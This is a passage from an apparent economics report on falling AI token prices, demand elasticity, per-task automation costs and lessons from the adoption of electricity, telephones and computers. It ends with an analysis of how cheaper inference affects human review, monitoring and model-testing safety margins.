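| Up 20% | 0.5 |
| No change | 1.0 |
| Down 10% | 1.3 |

Better models and growing familiarity would usually increase use even at constant prices. Ramp's *The tokenmaxxing comedown* reports that businesses' average monthly spending on tokens grew 13-fold in the year to January 2026. Some of that growth probably continued into the summer, which would put the elasticity below 1.

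Other factors held use down. Ramp points out that many engineers take August off, and it sees similar dips around November and December. Holidays don't explain why use stayed flat in September, though. Companies had also stopped encouraging waste. According to Axios' *Revenge of the AI bubble* (2026), Amazon shut down an internal ranking of token use after employees ran throwaway tasks to move up it.

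Budgets may be the most important explanation. Huang, Brookhart and Patel (2026), in *TokenBudgeting*, spoke to more than 50 corporate customers and found that token budgets had become the norm. A team that always spends its full budget has an elasticity of exactly 1, because it buys twice as many tokens when the price halves. That figure reflects the budget rule, not how much useful work the lower price made possible, and it would change as soon as the company set a new budget.

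The average price can also fall because usage changes. In the earlier caching example, an agent that rereads its files doubled a job's tokens, lowered the average price by 42% and raised the bill by 15%. The usual calculation would give an elasticity of about 1.3, even though no seller had changed a price. Some of the token growth in Ramp's data may be cached text like this.

#### October

AI spending started to grow again in October, rising 1.65%, according to Kharazian (2026) in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, Ramp's November update. The update also reports that the average token price fell 21% over the latest month. If the two periods match, token use rose about 29% and the implied elasticity is 1.07. This simple calculation gives an elasticity close to 1 for each month from August to October.

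The mix of departments buying AI also changed. Customer support teams accounted for 13.3% of the spending that Ramp could assign to a department in October, up from 0.8% in June. Engineering still accounted for 72%, but its spending was below its summer peak. Kharazian expects support teams to rely on cheaper, faster models. The long-run response to lower prices might look like this, with one use leveling off as another becomes affordable, but better models or a few large contracts could also explain the change.

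许's *AI交易裂缝扩大* reports that Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, argued that demand for computing is highly sensitive to price and may be unlimited only when computing is nearly free. High sensitivity would normally favor the Jevons paradox, but it is consistent with the flat spending if buyers respond to prices mainly by switching sellers, which makes elasticity high for each seller and low for the market as a whole.

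许 also reports a Goldman Sachs estimate that total token demand had grown about 18-fold since December 2025, and that demand for high-margin frontier models had grown half as fast. If spending had stayed flat, an 18-fold rise in tokens would have required prices to fall about 94%, far more than any index shows. But Goldman's figures draw partly on OpenRouter, where open-weight models and agents spread quickly, while Ramp's price index covers only OpenAI and Anthropic.

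#### Dividing growth by the price fall

Elasticity estimates from long series depend on which price is used. OpenRouter's weekly tokens grew 67-fold between December 2024 and March 2026. If prices fell 13-fold a year, Roodman and Bye's figure for a fixed capability, the implied elasticity over those 15 months is 1.3. If they fell 40% a year, Zhu's figure, it is 6.6. The average price customers paid barely changed in 2025, so that measure gives no meaningful elasticity.

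The calculation also counts usage growth from other causes as an effect of lower prices. Models became able to do work they couldn't do before at any price, and OpenRouter became better known. For forecasts a few months ahead, a market elasticity between 0.5 and 1 fits the evidence best. Over several years the elasticity could exceed 1, but nobody has measured it.

### From tokens to tasks

An elasticity for tokens averages over very different decisions. A company deciding whether to automate a task compares the whole cost of doing it with AI to the cost of the worker who does it now:

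cost per task = inference + checking + failure rate × cost of a failure + setup cost ÷ number of tasks

Suppose a task needs $0.80 of inference and $5 of an employee's time to check the result, for a total of $5.80. A 90% cut in token prices lowers the total by only 12%, to $5.08. The cut changes the company's decision only if having a person do the whole task costs between $5.08 and $5.80. If it costs more than that, automation already saved money before the cut, and if it costs less, automation is still too expensive.

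Failures and setup make inference an even smaller share of the total cost. If one task in ten fails and costs $15 to fix, and the company spends $20,000 setting up a system that will handle 10,000 tasks, the cost per task rises to $9.30. The same price cut then saves less than 8%.

This gives a way to estimate the token elasticity of one kind of work:

token elasticity ≈ inference's share of the total cost × elasticity of tasks to total cost

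If a 1% fall in total cost leads companies to automate 2% more of these tasks, and inference is 14% of that cost, the token elasticity is 0.14 × 2, or about 0.3. For work in which inference is 90% of the cost, it would be 1.8. A price cut would therefore reduce spending on tokens in the first case and increase it in the second.

The formula assumes that the work stays organized in the same way. At the lower price, inference for five attempts at the $5.80 task costs $0.40. If comparing the five answers halved the employee's checking time, the total would be $2.90, half the original, and the task would use five times as many tokens. Cheap inference can therefore matter a great deal where extra computing replaces human effort, provided the extra attempts catch real errors, which they may not do if all five runs of the same model make the same mistake.

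### Are agents becoming too expensive?

The philosopher Toby Ord argues that the rising number of tokens per task is a lasting economic burden. Much of the recent progress comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts. According to Ord, this training helps largely by letting models make good use of longer outputs, so someone must pay for the extra tokens every time a model performs a task. Unlike the cost of training, this cost can't be spread over all of a developer's customers.

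Ord also used METR data to estimate the hourly cost of AI labor. The data show how a model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete half the time, grows with the amount the user is willing to spend. Ord found the budget beyond which extra money barely lengthened the horizon, divided that budget by the horizon, and concluded that there was moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially.

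Dividing the budget by the horizon overstates hourly cost because the budget must cover the longest and most expensive tasks the model completes, which are much longer than the horizon. For GPT-5, the calculation in effect divides the price of a four-hour task by a 1.6-hour horizon. The model's successful runs on tasks of one to two hours had a median cost of $1.29, but this method needs a budget of more than $10 to reach a horizon in that range. Across models, it overstates the median hourly cost of successful runs by 9 to 64 times. Because the error varies so much, both the level and the trend of the estimates are unreliable.

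A more direct method is to divide the token cost of the tasks each model completed near its horizon by what a person would charge for the same work. In METR's data, the median ratio is about 3%, and it hasn't risen as horizons have grown from minutes to hours. Spending limits also make little difference to the growth in horizons. With each run capped at a thirty-second of the human cost, the horizon still doubled about every three months.

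The bill for a run can rise simply because the run replaces more human work. If a one-hour task costs $3 to automate and a ten-hour task costs $30, the bill is ten times larger, but the cost per hour of human work replaced is the same.

The 3% figure is also limited because it covers only successful runs. Among tasks of the same length, models tend to succeed on the cheaper ones, and reasoning models' failed attempts are expensive. METR's tasks also come with clear instructions, while an engineer often spends much of a job working out what the task is. An agent without that context may run up costs exploring many wrong approaches.

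The figure also leaves out the cost of checking the AI's work. Suppose a person would do a task for $100, while each attempt by an agent costs $3, succeeds half the time, and takes $15 of an employee's time to check. On average, the company needs two attempts, which cost $6 in inference and $30 in checking. The total of $36 is well below $100, but a 90% cut in inference prices would save only $5.40, so the AI's price isn't what keeps companies from using it for tasks like these.

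Epoch AI instead replies to Ord that all the models in Ord's comparison were among the best available when they came out, so the comparison doesn't show how cheaply later models can do the same work. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a fixed capability falls very roughly 5- to 10-fold a year. At those rates, if the first AI able to build a copy of a complex web interface charged $50,000, the price would be $5,000 to $10,000 a year later and $500 to $2,000 after two years.

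Ord's concern still applies when the first model able to do the work costs more than a person. Deployment would then be delayed until prices fell, which takes a year or two in Epoch AI's example. The evidence suggests that such delays are uncommon for the tasks METR measures. They are more likely for jobs that need many parallel attempts, or for work that people do quickly and cheaply.

### Where price limits deployment

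Price matters most where tokens make up most of the cost and nobody checks each result.

*Bulk text* is the clearest case. A company that wants to summarize every customer call, translate every product review or label millions of documents may never have paid people to do it, so the price of AI should be compared with the value of the output, which can be a fraction of a cent. In late 2025, Demirer and colleagues found that OpenRouter customers paid an average of $0.17 per million input tokens for translation and $0.16 for legal work, compared with $1.40 for search engine optimization. OpenAI says its lower prices for Luna and Terra make high-volume work economical at much greater scale. Although this is a seller's claim, simple arithmetic supports it. If summarizing a call costs 2 cents and the summary is worth 1 cent, an 80% price cut turns a loss into a profit.

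Price can limit *long agent runs* when the agent works for hours without supervision and a computer can test the result, such as whether software runs faster or a proof is correct. An overnight run with a one in four chance of saving $1,000 isn't worth starting at $400, but it is at $100.

*No sign of autonomous AI in spending data* (Stevens, 2026) found that businesses' token use follows the working week. If agents ran evenly around the clock, Sunday would have a seventh of the week's tokens, or 14.3%. Its share was 9.8% in the last quarter of 2025 and 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, about the same as for card payments. Stevens concludes that employees still start and supervise most of the work. The Sunday share fell while tokens were getting cheaper, which suggests that price wasn't the main reason agents were idle at weekends. Unsupervised use could still have grown if weekday use grew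 faster.

*Free consumer use* depends less directly on price. Users pay nothing, so a lower token price doesn't affect them until the seller raises usage limits or offers a better model. Suppose a free user sends 300 messages a month, each costing 0.2 cents to serve, and brings in 40 cents of advertising revenue. The seller loses 20 cents a month on that user. If serving costs halve, it makes 10 cents a month and has a reason to attract more free users or let each of them do more.

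Price matters much less for work in which a person must approve each result, mistakes have serious consequences, or the company must rebuild its processes before AI is useful. A bank reviewing loan applications or a hospital drafting patient notes would gain little from a 90% cut in token prices if employees still read every page. This is consistent with a survey of 951 large companies by the consulting firm Bain, cited by Axios, which found that savings from AI were well below projections, though most of the companies planned to spend more.

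### Combining the uses

A forecaster can estimate each kind of use separately and then add the estimates. The next table uses invented shares and elasticities for a market that starts with $100 of spending and in which the price halves twice.

| Use | Elasticity | Spending at first | After one halving | After two halvings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work that employees check | 0.3 | $60 | $37 | $23 |
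| Long agent runs | 1.3 | $25 | $31 | $38 |
| Bulk text | 1.8 | $15 | $26 | $45 |
| Total | | $100 | $94 | $106 |

The first price cut lowers total spending by 6%, and the second raises it by 13%. The average elasticity rises from below 1 to above 1 because price-sensitive uses have grown into a larger part of the market, although no single use has become more sensitive to price. A few months of flat spending are therefore weak evidence that spending will stay flat as prices keep falling.

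The result depends on the shares as much as on the elasticities. If checked work made up $80 of the first $100 and the other two uses $10 each, spending would drop to $79 after prices halved once and $76 after they halved twice. Ramp's figures by department are a rough way to track these shares, since customer support is closer to bulk text than engineering is. But they don't include the most important number for this forecast, which is how much of each department's work an employee checks.

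## Using earlier technologies to forecast the speed of adoption

Earlier technologies provide longer records than the few months of token prices, which are too short to show how quickly an economy will change the way it works. Electricity, telephones and computers all became cheaper over decades while firms and households worked out how to use them, and economists have described their spread with a simple curve.

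### The adoption curve

Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, studied how quickly American farmers switched to hybrid seed. The economist Sutch describes the data as the percentage of corn acreage planted with hybrids, and the curve they traced as a lazy S. Griliches fitted the same logistic formula to each state and district:

share using it = K ÷ (1 + e^−(a + b × t))

Here t is the time in years, and K is the ceiling, the share that eventually adopts. The slope b sets how fast use approaches the ceiling, and a sets when the rise begins. Use grows slowly at first, grows fastest at half the ceiling, and then levels off. Going from 10% to 90% of the ceiling takes 4.4 ÷ b years, so a slope of 0.4 means 11 years.

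Price affects all three parameters of the formula, although it doesn't appear in it. *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* (1960) attributes regional differences in the use of hybrid corn to how profitable the switch was. Seed companies entered the most promising areas first, which set the starting dates, and farmers who gained more switched faster and more completely. A lower price has the same effects because it makes adoption more profitable.

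Griliches later said he was not entirely happy with a curve in which adoption depends only on time, and he had also tried a model that tied the rate of adoption directly to profitability. Predicting adoption from a price forecast requires something closer to that second model. The table uses invented values to show how a price cut could affect a technology that 10% of firms use today.

| | No price cut | Price cut raises the ceiling | Price cut raises the ceiling and the slope |
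|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling | 40% | 60% | 60% |
| Slope | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Use after 3 years | 21% | 24% | 28% |
| Use after 10 years | 38% | 55% | 58% |

Raising the adoption ceiling by half adds only three percentage points to adoption after three years, but 17 after ten. It is therefore very hard to estimate the ceiling from early adoption data, and forecasts that fit the same early data can differ widely in later years.

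### How long technologies take to arrive

*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) measured the time between a technology's invention and its adoption in a given country. Across 15 technologies and 166 countries, the average was 45 years. In the 2008 version, the average was 47 years, the median was 35, and the standard deviation was 39. Differences between technologies accounted for 54% of the variation, and differences between countries accounted for 18%.

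Newer technologies have reached countries sooner after their invention. Steamships, motor ships and railroads took about a century to reach half of the countries, while personal computers and the internet took less than 15 years. On average, the lag between a technology's invention and its adoption in a country was 4.3 years shorter for a technology invented ten years later. Comin and Hobijn note that this trend can't continue forever. Starting from the internet's seven-year lag in Singapore and Hong Kong, the trend would bring the lag to zero for anything invented about 16 years after the internet. The trend supports a short lag for AI but can't be used to estimate its length.

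People in most countries could use an AI chatbot within months of its release, but how much they use it is a separate matter. *How do new technologies diffuse*, which extends the study to 31 technologies and 139 countries, found an average adoption lag of 41 years and that developing economies used the technologies about half as intensively as advanced ones. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, found that the logistic curve no longer fits once intensity of use is included. The curve is therefore a reasonable model for the share of firms that use AI, but a poor one for the number of tokens they consume.

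### Electricity and the redesigned factory

The average American price of electricity fell 41% in 15 years, from 3.36 cents per kilowatt-hour in 1902 to 1.97 cents in 1917, according to *The Origins of Political Electricity* (Bradley, 1996). General prices rose over those years, so the real fall was larger. Power Magazine cites an estimate by The Economist that the real price fell 6% a year between 1890 and 1920.

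Factories switched to electric motors over about three decades. The table combines three series from Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*.

| Year | Electric share of power for driving machinery | Output per hour worked (1879 = 100) | Output per unit of capital (1879 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | Under 5% | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | 25% | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | 53% | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | 78% | 322 | 75 |

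Fitting a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100% to the first and last rows gives a slope of about 0.14, at which the electric share takes 31 years to rise from 10% to 90%. The productivity gains came later than the motors. Between 1909 and 1919, the electric share more than doubled while output per hour rose 12%. In the next decade, the share rose by a similar number of points and output per hour rose 72%.

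The economic historian Paul David argued that the productivity gains from electricity had to wait until manufacturers redesigned their factories. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long shafts under the ceiling, and belts carried the power to the machines. Managers had to line up the machines along the shafts, and all the shafts turned even when only one machine was running. The earliest electric factories replaced the engine with a motor and kept the shafts. Later, manufacturers gave each group of machines its own motor. They couldn't arrange the machines in the order that suited production, put cranes overhead and let in more light until each machine had its own motor.

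Devine found that power made up only 0.5% to 3% of the cost of making a product, so cheaper power alone saved manufacturers little. If a product costs $100 to make, with $50 going to materials, $2 to power and $48 to labor and equipment, a 41% cut in the price of power saves 82 cents. Manufacturers who gave each machine its own motor commonly reported 20% to 30% more output from the same workers, machines and floor space. A 25% gain would save $9.60 on labor and equipment, about 12 times as much as the cheaper power.

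Factory owners had good reasons to wait. Giving every machine its own motor took five to seven times as much motor capacity as driving machines in groups. In 1901, machine tools were generally not ready to be connected directly to a motor, and by 1904 several of the largest lathe makers had adapted only 30% of their models. Few owners would scrap equipment that still worked, so new plants tended to change first. One shoe factory in Maine kept its electrically driven line shafts until 1962. Power companies also had to teach their customers. In 1905, Detroit Edison offered to lend manufacturers motors and to engineer and install them for free, which removed an obstacle that a lower price per kilowatt-hour would not have removed.

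David and Wright later measured the delay more broadly in *Historical Reflections on the Future of the ICT Revolution*. They report that American manufacturers' output per unit of capital and labor grew less than 1% a year for about three decades, then more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929. *Gains from factory electrification* (2025) found that in North Carolina between 1905 and 1926, manufacturers who electrified raised their productivity and output relative to those who didn't. It attributes delays partly to slow progress in power transmission and financial markets.

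The evidence that electricity caused the boom of the 1920s is weaker. Ristuccia and Solomou's *Can general purpose technology theory explain economic growth* (2014) compared manufacturing in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Japan and found no general productivity boost from the spread of electric power. American firms were also changing in other ways. Devine's *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing* cites Alfred Chandler's work on large companies run by salaried managers, which matured at about the same time. So the history of electricity is good evidence that reorganization takes decades, but not that a productivity boom always follows.

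### Computers got cheaper faster and spread more slowly

Jovanovic and Rousseau (2005) compared electricity with information technology (IT) in *General Purpose Technologies*. Relative to consumer prices, electricity became about 10 times cheaper over most of the twentieth century, and computers became about 10,000 times cheaper in the four decades after 1960. They write in their summary that IT's price fell at least 100 times faster, but computer prices fell about 21% a year and electricity prices about 2%, which is closer to 10 times faster.

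IT spread more slowly than electricity. Jovanovic and Rousseau date each technology's start to the year when it reached 1% of the relevant total in the median industry, which was 1894 for electricity and 1971 for IT. Growth stopped accelerating about 11 years later for electricity in factories and about 26 years later for IT in firms' capital. Some industries adopted computers early, while others made little use of them until after 1985. Productivity grew slowly in the early decades of both technologies, and Jovanovic and Rousseau wrote in 2005 that computers were only just starting to show up in the productivity figures.

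Households adopted personal computers at about the same pace as electricity, which Jovanovic and Rousseau found puzzling given how quickly computers became cheaper. They attribute the pace of electrification to the difficulty of wiring rural homes, and the pace of computer adoption to the difficulty of learning to use the machine.

A fast price fall can itself slow adoption by giving buyers a reason to wait. The yearly cost of owning equipment is roughly:

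price × (interest rate + wear + yearly fall in price)

Suppose a firm can buy a computer system for $100,000 that would bring in $30,000 a year, with interest at 5% and wear at 10% a year. If the system's price is stable, owning it costs $15,000 a year and the firm should buy. If the price falls 30% a year, the system's lost value raises the first-year cost to $45,000, and the firm does better to wait a little over a year. AI users mostly avoid this problem because they pay by the token. But a company that expects coding agents to halve the cost of connecting its systems to AI by next year has the same reason to wait.

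### Two lessons about market structure

Electric utilities and telephone companies both began as capital-intensive businesses in which incumbents had large advantages, but their histories support different predictions about a concentrated AI market.

In 1898, Samuel Insull, who ran Chicago's main electric company, proposed that each utility should have a monopoly in its area and that public officials should set its rates at cost plus a reasonable profit. He argued that competition made investors nervous and raised borrowing costs. By 1915, 33 states had commissions that regulated electricity. Bradley, who opposes this kind of regulation, points out that prices were already falling. They fell about 3% a year from 1902 to 1912, and 4.5% a year over the next five years as more states regulated. The timing doesn't show whether commissions made a difference, because utilities were also switching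 to larger and cheaper steam turbines.

A better test compares states with and without regulation. In 1962, George Stigler and Claire Friedland compared electricity prices from the early 1920s, when about a third of states had no regulation, and found a difference of less than 5%. Sam Peltzman explains in Chicago Booth Review (1993) that part of this result came from data-coding mistakes. The corrected estimate is that regulation lowered prices by about a quarter and raised output by more than half, which implies a price elasticity of at least 1.4. This estimate is statistically weak, and later studies replaced it.

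Utilities also had commercial reasons to cut their rates. Large turbines produced cheap power only if customers used enough of it, and daytime sales to factories made use of generators built for evening lighting. AI sellers have a similar incentive to keep their chips busy, so a few large AI companies could keep cutting prices as their costs fall. But no commission sets their rates, so they may not pass on the whole saving, and the markup formula still applies.

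Telephone adoption in the United States sped up after Bell lost its monopoly. Bell's main patents expired in 1893 and 1894, when the country had about 270,000 telephones, mostly in city centers. The number had grown about 7% a year since 1885. Thousands of independent companies then entered the market, many of them in towns and rural areas that Bell had neglected. By 1907, there were about six million telephones, about half of them run by independents, which amounts to growth of about 25% a year. Bell's average revenue per telephone roughly halved over the period. Some of the growth in telephones would have happened anyway, as equipment improved and the economy recovered from the depression of the 1890s.

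Similarly, a price index for existing AI customers can leave out much of the harm from market concentration. If two companies sold the best models mainly to large enterprises, list prices might look reasonable while small firms, public agencies and speakers of less common languages got little that suited them. Open-weight models now play a similar role to the independents. A forecaster who expects those models to disappear should predict a lower ceiling on adoption as well as higher prices.

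### How fast AI gets cheaper, compared with other technologies

Roodman and Bye compared the 13-fold annual fall in AI's price with the records of four other technologies. They found that AI's price fell 4 times faster than DNA sequencing's and 54 times faster than electricity's. Reading these multiples as ratios of annual log changes gives the rates in the table.

| Technology | How many times faster AI's price fell | Implied fall per year | Time for the price to fall tenfold |
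|---|---|---|---|
| AI | | 92% | 11 months |
| DNA sequencing | 4 | 47% | 3.6 years |
| Computing | 6 | 35% | 5.4 years |
| Lithium batteries | 18 | 13% | 16 years |
| Electricity, century to 1973 | 54 | 5% | 48 years |

The comparison somewhat overstates how much AI prices have fallen for users. A kilowatt-hour does the same work every year, so its price is a good measure of what users paid for that work, but few AI buyers get the full 13-fold fall. Zhu estimates that prices across the whole list fell 40% a year, which is close to the rate for computing and about 11 times faster than the rate for electricity.

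Even if inference prices fell 13-fold a year, AI would not be adopted 54 times faster than electric motors were in factories. If adoption time shrank in proportion to the speed of the price fall, AI would go from 10% to 90% use in seven months, compared with 31 years for the motors. Nothing in the history of computers supports such a proportional speedup. Falling prices speed up adoption only while price is the obstacle. Price was rarely the obstacle for factories that spent 2% of their costs on power, and it rarely is for AI tasks that need a lot of checking.

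According to the blog Conversable Economist, a May 2026 study by Korinek and McKelvey estimates that quality-adjusted AI output grows more than 2,000% a year. The blog's author points out that the value to users need not grow nearly as fast, since faster or stronger tools may add little beyond some point.

### The productivity J-curve

Firms pay to redesign work before they benefit from it, and *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson) shows how this distorts productivity statistics. When a firm adopts a general-purpose technology, it trains its staff, reorganizes its work and builds new processes. Accountants record the wages for this as a cost but usually don't record the new processes as an asset. Measured productivity falls while the firm is investing and overshoots once the unrecorded asset starts to raise output, so a chart of it over time looks like a J.

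Suppose a firm normally turns $100 of labor and equipment into $100 of output. For a year it spends a tenth of its effort on redesigning its work, and later the new processes raise output.

| | Redesign year | Later year |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded output | $90 | $112 |
| Value of new processes created | $10 | $0 |
| Recorded inputs | $100 | $100 |
| Value of the processes used up or worn out | $0 | $5 |
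| Measured productivity | 0.90 | 1.12 |
| Productivity with the processes counted | 1.00 | 1.07 |

The official figure understates productivity in the year of the redesign and overstates it later. After counting the investment of this kind that accompanied computers and software, Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated that American productivity was 15.9% higher than the official figures by the end of 2017.

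The J-curve is easy to misuse because any disappointing productivity figure can be explained away as the effect of investment that will raise productivity later. It is useful only with evidence that firms are actually investing, such as hours of training, spending on integration and the number of processes they have rebuilt. If token use rises while those stay flat, there is no reason to expect productivity to rise later.

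### AI's record so far

The share of US firms using AI to produce goods or services rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to 9.7% in early August 2025, according to a regular Census Bureau survey. The bureau later widened the question to cover any business function, which gives a higher figure, so the two series aren't directly comparable. Among businesses on Ramp's platform, which skew toward early adopters of new software, around 45% were paying for AI in late 2025.

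The Census figures imply a logistic slope of about 0.54 if the ceiling is 100%. At that pace, use would go from 10% to 90% in about eight years, roughly four times as fast as electric motors spread through factories. The next table extrapolates from the same two data points using two different ceilings.

| Ceiling | Fitted slope | December 2026 | December 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of firms | 0.54 | 18% | 67% |
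| 50% of firms | 0.58 | 17% | 42% |

The two curves are almost identical today but 25 points apart four years from now, so early data are again little help in choosing between them. It would be better to ask which kinds of firm have no profitable use for AI, and why.

The share of firms using AI is also a poor measure of how much they use it. A firm counts as a user if one employee drafts a few documents with AI, just as a factory counted as electric if a motor turned its old shafts. A few large buyers account for most spending, and business token use still follows the working week. This is consistent with many firms having tried AI but few having reorganized their work around it.

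*Is Software Eating the World* (Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues, 2026) models the delay between falling AI prices and adoption. In its framework, AI developers use AI to build better AI, which keeps lowering the price for everyone else. Firms in the rest of the economy respond only as they accumulate organizational capital, meaning redesigned processes, their own new inventions and trained staff. A falling price is therefore an early sign of adoption, with a delay that depends on these investments. The paper's AI price index alone would suggest that AI will spread widely, but its estimates of how firms substitute between inputs are less encouraging. Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues interpret the results as a sign that firms have so far invested too little in reorganization.

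They also connect the delay to "weak links," a model in which the tasks AI can't do limit total output. Suppose a worker handles a case in ten steps of one hour each. If AI does five of the steps instantly and for free, the worker can handle twice as many cases, and no further price cut will raise that number. Further gains then depend on AI doing more of the steps or the firm removing some.

National statistics can understate or overstate AI adoption. Firms often buy AI through cloud subscriptions, which statisticians record as running costs instead of investment, so investment figures miss some adoption. And a few AI developers account for most AI investment, so a rise in the total may reflect their spending rather than any change in ordinary firms.

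### How AI differs from earlier technologies

The strongest reason to expect faster adoption is that people need little new equipment to use AI, since it runs through phones, laptops and software they already have. The need for wires, motors and new machine tools delayed the adoption of electricity, and the need for networks delayed that of early computers. Users can also start with a $20 subscription and stop the next month, which removes most of the risk of buying too early.

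AI may also be able to help install itself. Detroit Edison had to send engineers to customers, while a coding agent can write the software that connects a model to a company's records, prepare training materials and test the result. If that cuts setup costs, AI will have lowered a barrier to its own adoption, which electric motors couldn't do. Developers also improve AI quickly enough to remove some obstacles without any action by the user. For example, a more reliable model needs less checking.

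These differences mostly shorten the time to first use, but the historical delays came mostly from reorganization. An agent can write integration code in an afternoon, but managers still have to decide who may see which data, who is responsible for an error and which jobs change. Staff and regulators may object to the answers. Firms that have just learned to work with one model may also face a new one within months. Old equipment slows adoption less than it did in 1905, but old contracts, software and habits still slow it.

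New firms can partly avoid the delay of replacing old processes, since they have none. Jovanovic and Rousseau found that newly listed companies made up a larger share of stock market value while electricity and IT were spreading. Industries with more new listings also tended to adopt the technology more, though the link was not statistically significant. If AI spreads mainly through new firms, the speed of adoption will depend on how quickly they can win customers from established firms, which takes years in industries such as banking and health care.

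The growth rate in the Census data is probably the best single piece of evidence on these arguments, and it supports a middle position. AI is spreading among firms several times faster than electric motors did, but far more slowly than its price is falling. No survey tracks deep use well, but a growth rate between the electricity rate and the Census rate seems reasonable for it.

### From a price path to a range of adoption speeds

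1. Choose one kind of work and a measure of use that someone will keep collecting, such as the share of insurance claims that an agent processes.
2. Convert the price forecast into a forecast of the cost per finished task, including checking, failures and setup.
3. Estimate the ceiling by working out the share of tasks for which that cost is lower than the cost of the present method.
4. Choose a low and a high slope. A slope of 0.14 suits work that firms must rebuild from the ground up, and 0.54 suits work to which they can simply add AI.
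5. Calculate use for each combination of price path and slope, and report the whole range.

Suppose AI handles 10% of one kind of office task today. Each task takes $2 of inference and $3 of an employee's time to check the result. Doing a task by hand costs between $0 and $10, spread evenly across tasks, so AI is now cheaper for half of them. The table uses the cost three years from now to set the ceiling. Inference will cost 43 cents by then if prices fall 40% a year, and almost nothing if they fall 13-fold a year.

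| Price path | Checking cost | Ceiling | Slope | Use after 5 years | Use after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Down 40% a year | $3.00 | 66% | 0.14 | 17% | 28% |
| Down 13-fold a year | $3.00 | 70% | 0.14 | 18% | 28% |
| Down 40% a year | $3.00 | 66% | 0.54 | 48% | 64% |
| Down 13-fold a year | $3.00 | 70% | 0.54 | 50% | 68% |
| Down 13-fold a year | $1.50 | 85% | 0.54 | 57% | 82% |

After three years, inference costs almost 500 times more on the slow price path than on the fast one, but use after five years differs by at most two percentage points. The slope of the adoption curve makes a difference of about 30 points. Following Griliches, a lower price should also make the slope a little steeper. But the fast path raises the average saving on a profitable task by only 7%, so even if the slope rose by the same percentage, use after five years would rise by about two more points.

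The result is very different for work that nobody checks. Suppose a company could summarize millions of documents, with the value of each summary spread evenly between 0 and 10 cents, and inference costs 8 cents per summary. Summaries are worthwhile for 20% of the documents today. A year later, they are worthwhile for 52% if prices fall 40%, and for 94% if prices fall 13-fold. The assumed price path matters more than anything else in this forecast because the company has almost nothing to reorganize.

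The inputs need updating as evidence arrives, and the most useful evidence is often about something other than tokens. A drop in the time employees spend checking AI's work would raise the ceiling in the office example far more than another price cut. Growth in spending on training and integration would justify a steeper slope. If prices keep falling for a year but neither checking time nor spending on training and integration changes, the forecaster should move toward the slower rows of the table.

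## Judging what a price path does to safety margins

Faster adoption leaves people less time to test AI systems, watch how they behave and correct them. The *safety margin* is the slack between the testing, monitoring and human review that a deployment needs and what it gets. A forecaster can estimate it as a ratio for each safeguard:

safety margin = amount supplied ÷ amount needed

A ratio of 1 means the deployment has exactly enough. Time is also a safeguard, because lawmakers, insurers and employers need it to respond to what new models can do.

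| Safeguard | The need grows with | Effect of cheaper inference on supply |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | The number and ability of new models | Cheaper test runs, but stronger models need longer ones |
| Monitoring during use | The number of tasks | More monitoring for the same money |
| Human review | The number of tasks | Little, because reviewers are people |
| Time for rules and institutions | The speed at which abilities spread | Less time |

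Monitoring can replace some human review, but neither can make up for a test that missed a danger before release. Estimating the ratios separately is therefore better than averaging them.

### When use outgrows review

Suppose an AI agent handles 100,000 tasks a day, employees have time to check 5,000 of them, and the company has worked out that it needs to check 2%. It checks 5%, so its safety margin is 5% divided by 2%, or 2.5. If use grows tenfold and the company hires no more reviewers, the share checked falls to 0.5% and the margin to 0.25.

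The next table shows the same company after a year on two price paths: Zhu's 40% fall and Roodman and Bye's 13-fold fall.

| Fall in price | Elasticity | Growth in tasks | Share reviewed | Safety margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.5 | 1.3 times | 3.9% | 1.9 |
| 40% | 1 | 1.7 times | 3.0% | 1.5 |
| 13-fold | 0.5 | 3.6 times | 1.4% | 0.7 |
| 13-fold | 1 | 13 times | 0.4% | 0.2 |

Better models would also increase use, which would lower the shares further.

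Where an employee must check every result, the cost of checking limits use and preserves the safety margin. But cheaper inference makes it more tempting to skip the check. In the earlier example of a task with $0.80 of inference and $5 of checking, an unchecked task costs about a seventh as much as a checked one. After a 90% cut in the inference price, it costs about a sixty-fourth as much ($0.08 against $5.08), so a company willing to skip checks could afford to use AI for far more work.

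### Dangerous abilities and the cost of testing

Cheaper inference also shortens the time between a model gaining a dangerous ability and many people being able to afford it. Suppose misusing the ability costs 100 times what a typical wrongdoer can pay. They could afford it in about 22 months if the cost fell 13-fold a year, and in nine years if it fell 40% a year. The faster rate fits this case better, because a wrongdoer would use whichever model did the job most cheaply.

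The seller of a closed model can look for misuse and cut customers off, but nobody can do that for a model running on its user's own computer. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) estimates that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card are a year or less behind the frontier. That estimate comes from general benchmarks, and a particular dangerous ability could reach these models sooner or take longer.

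Testing new models hasn't become cheaper as inference prices have fallen. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach and colleagues calculated the cost of running entire benchmarks on each new model. The price of reaching a given score fell, but the cost of running GPQA Diamond rose, and the average cost of running SWE-bench Verified stayed about the same, with some models costing thousands of dollars to run. Evaluators can't save money by switching to a cheaper model because they need to test the newest one, which tends to be larger and to reason for longer.

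Tests of long agent runs will probably become even more expensive. Inference for a task near a model's limit consistently costs about 3% of what a person would charge, and the length of those tasks doubles every 5.5 months for the best closed models. The cost of testing each new model at its limit would therefore rise about 4.5-fold a year, and an evaluator with a fixed budget could run less than a quarter as many tests after one year.

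High costs also mean fewer people can check a developer's claims. Gundlach and colleagues cite a benchmark for long texts that cost $5,000 to run on GPT-4. They warn that small academic groups are leaving such work to private firms, which publish only some of their data.

### Buying safety with cheap inference

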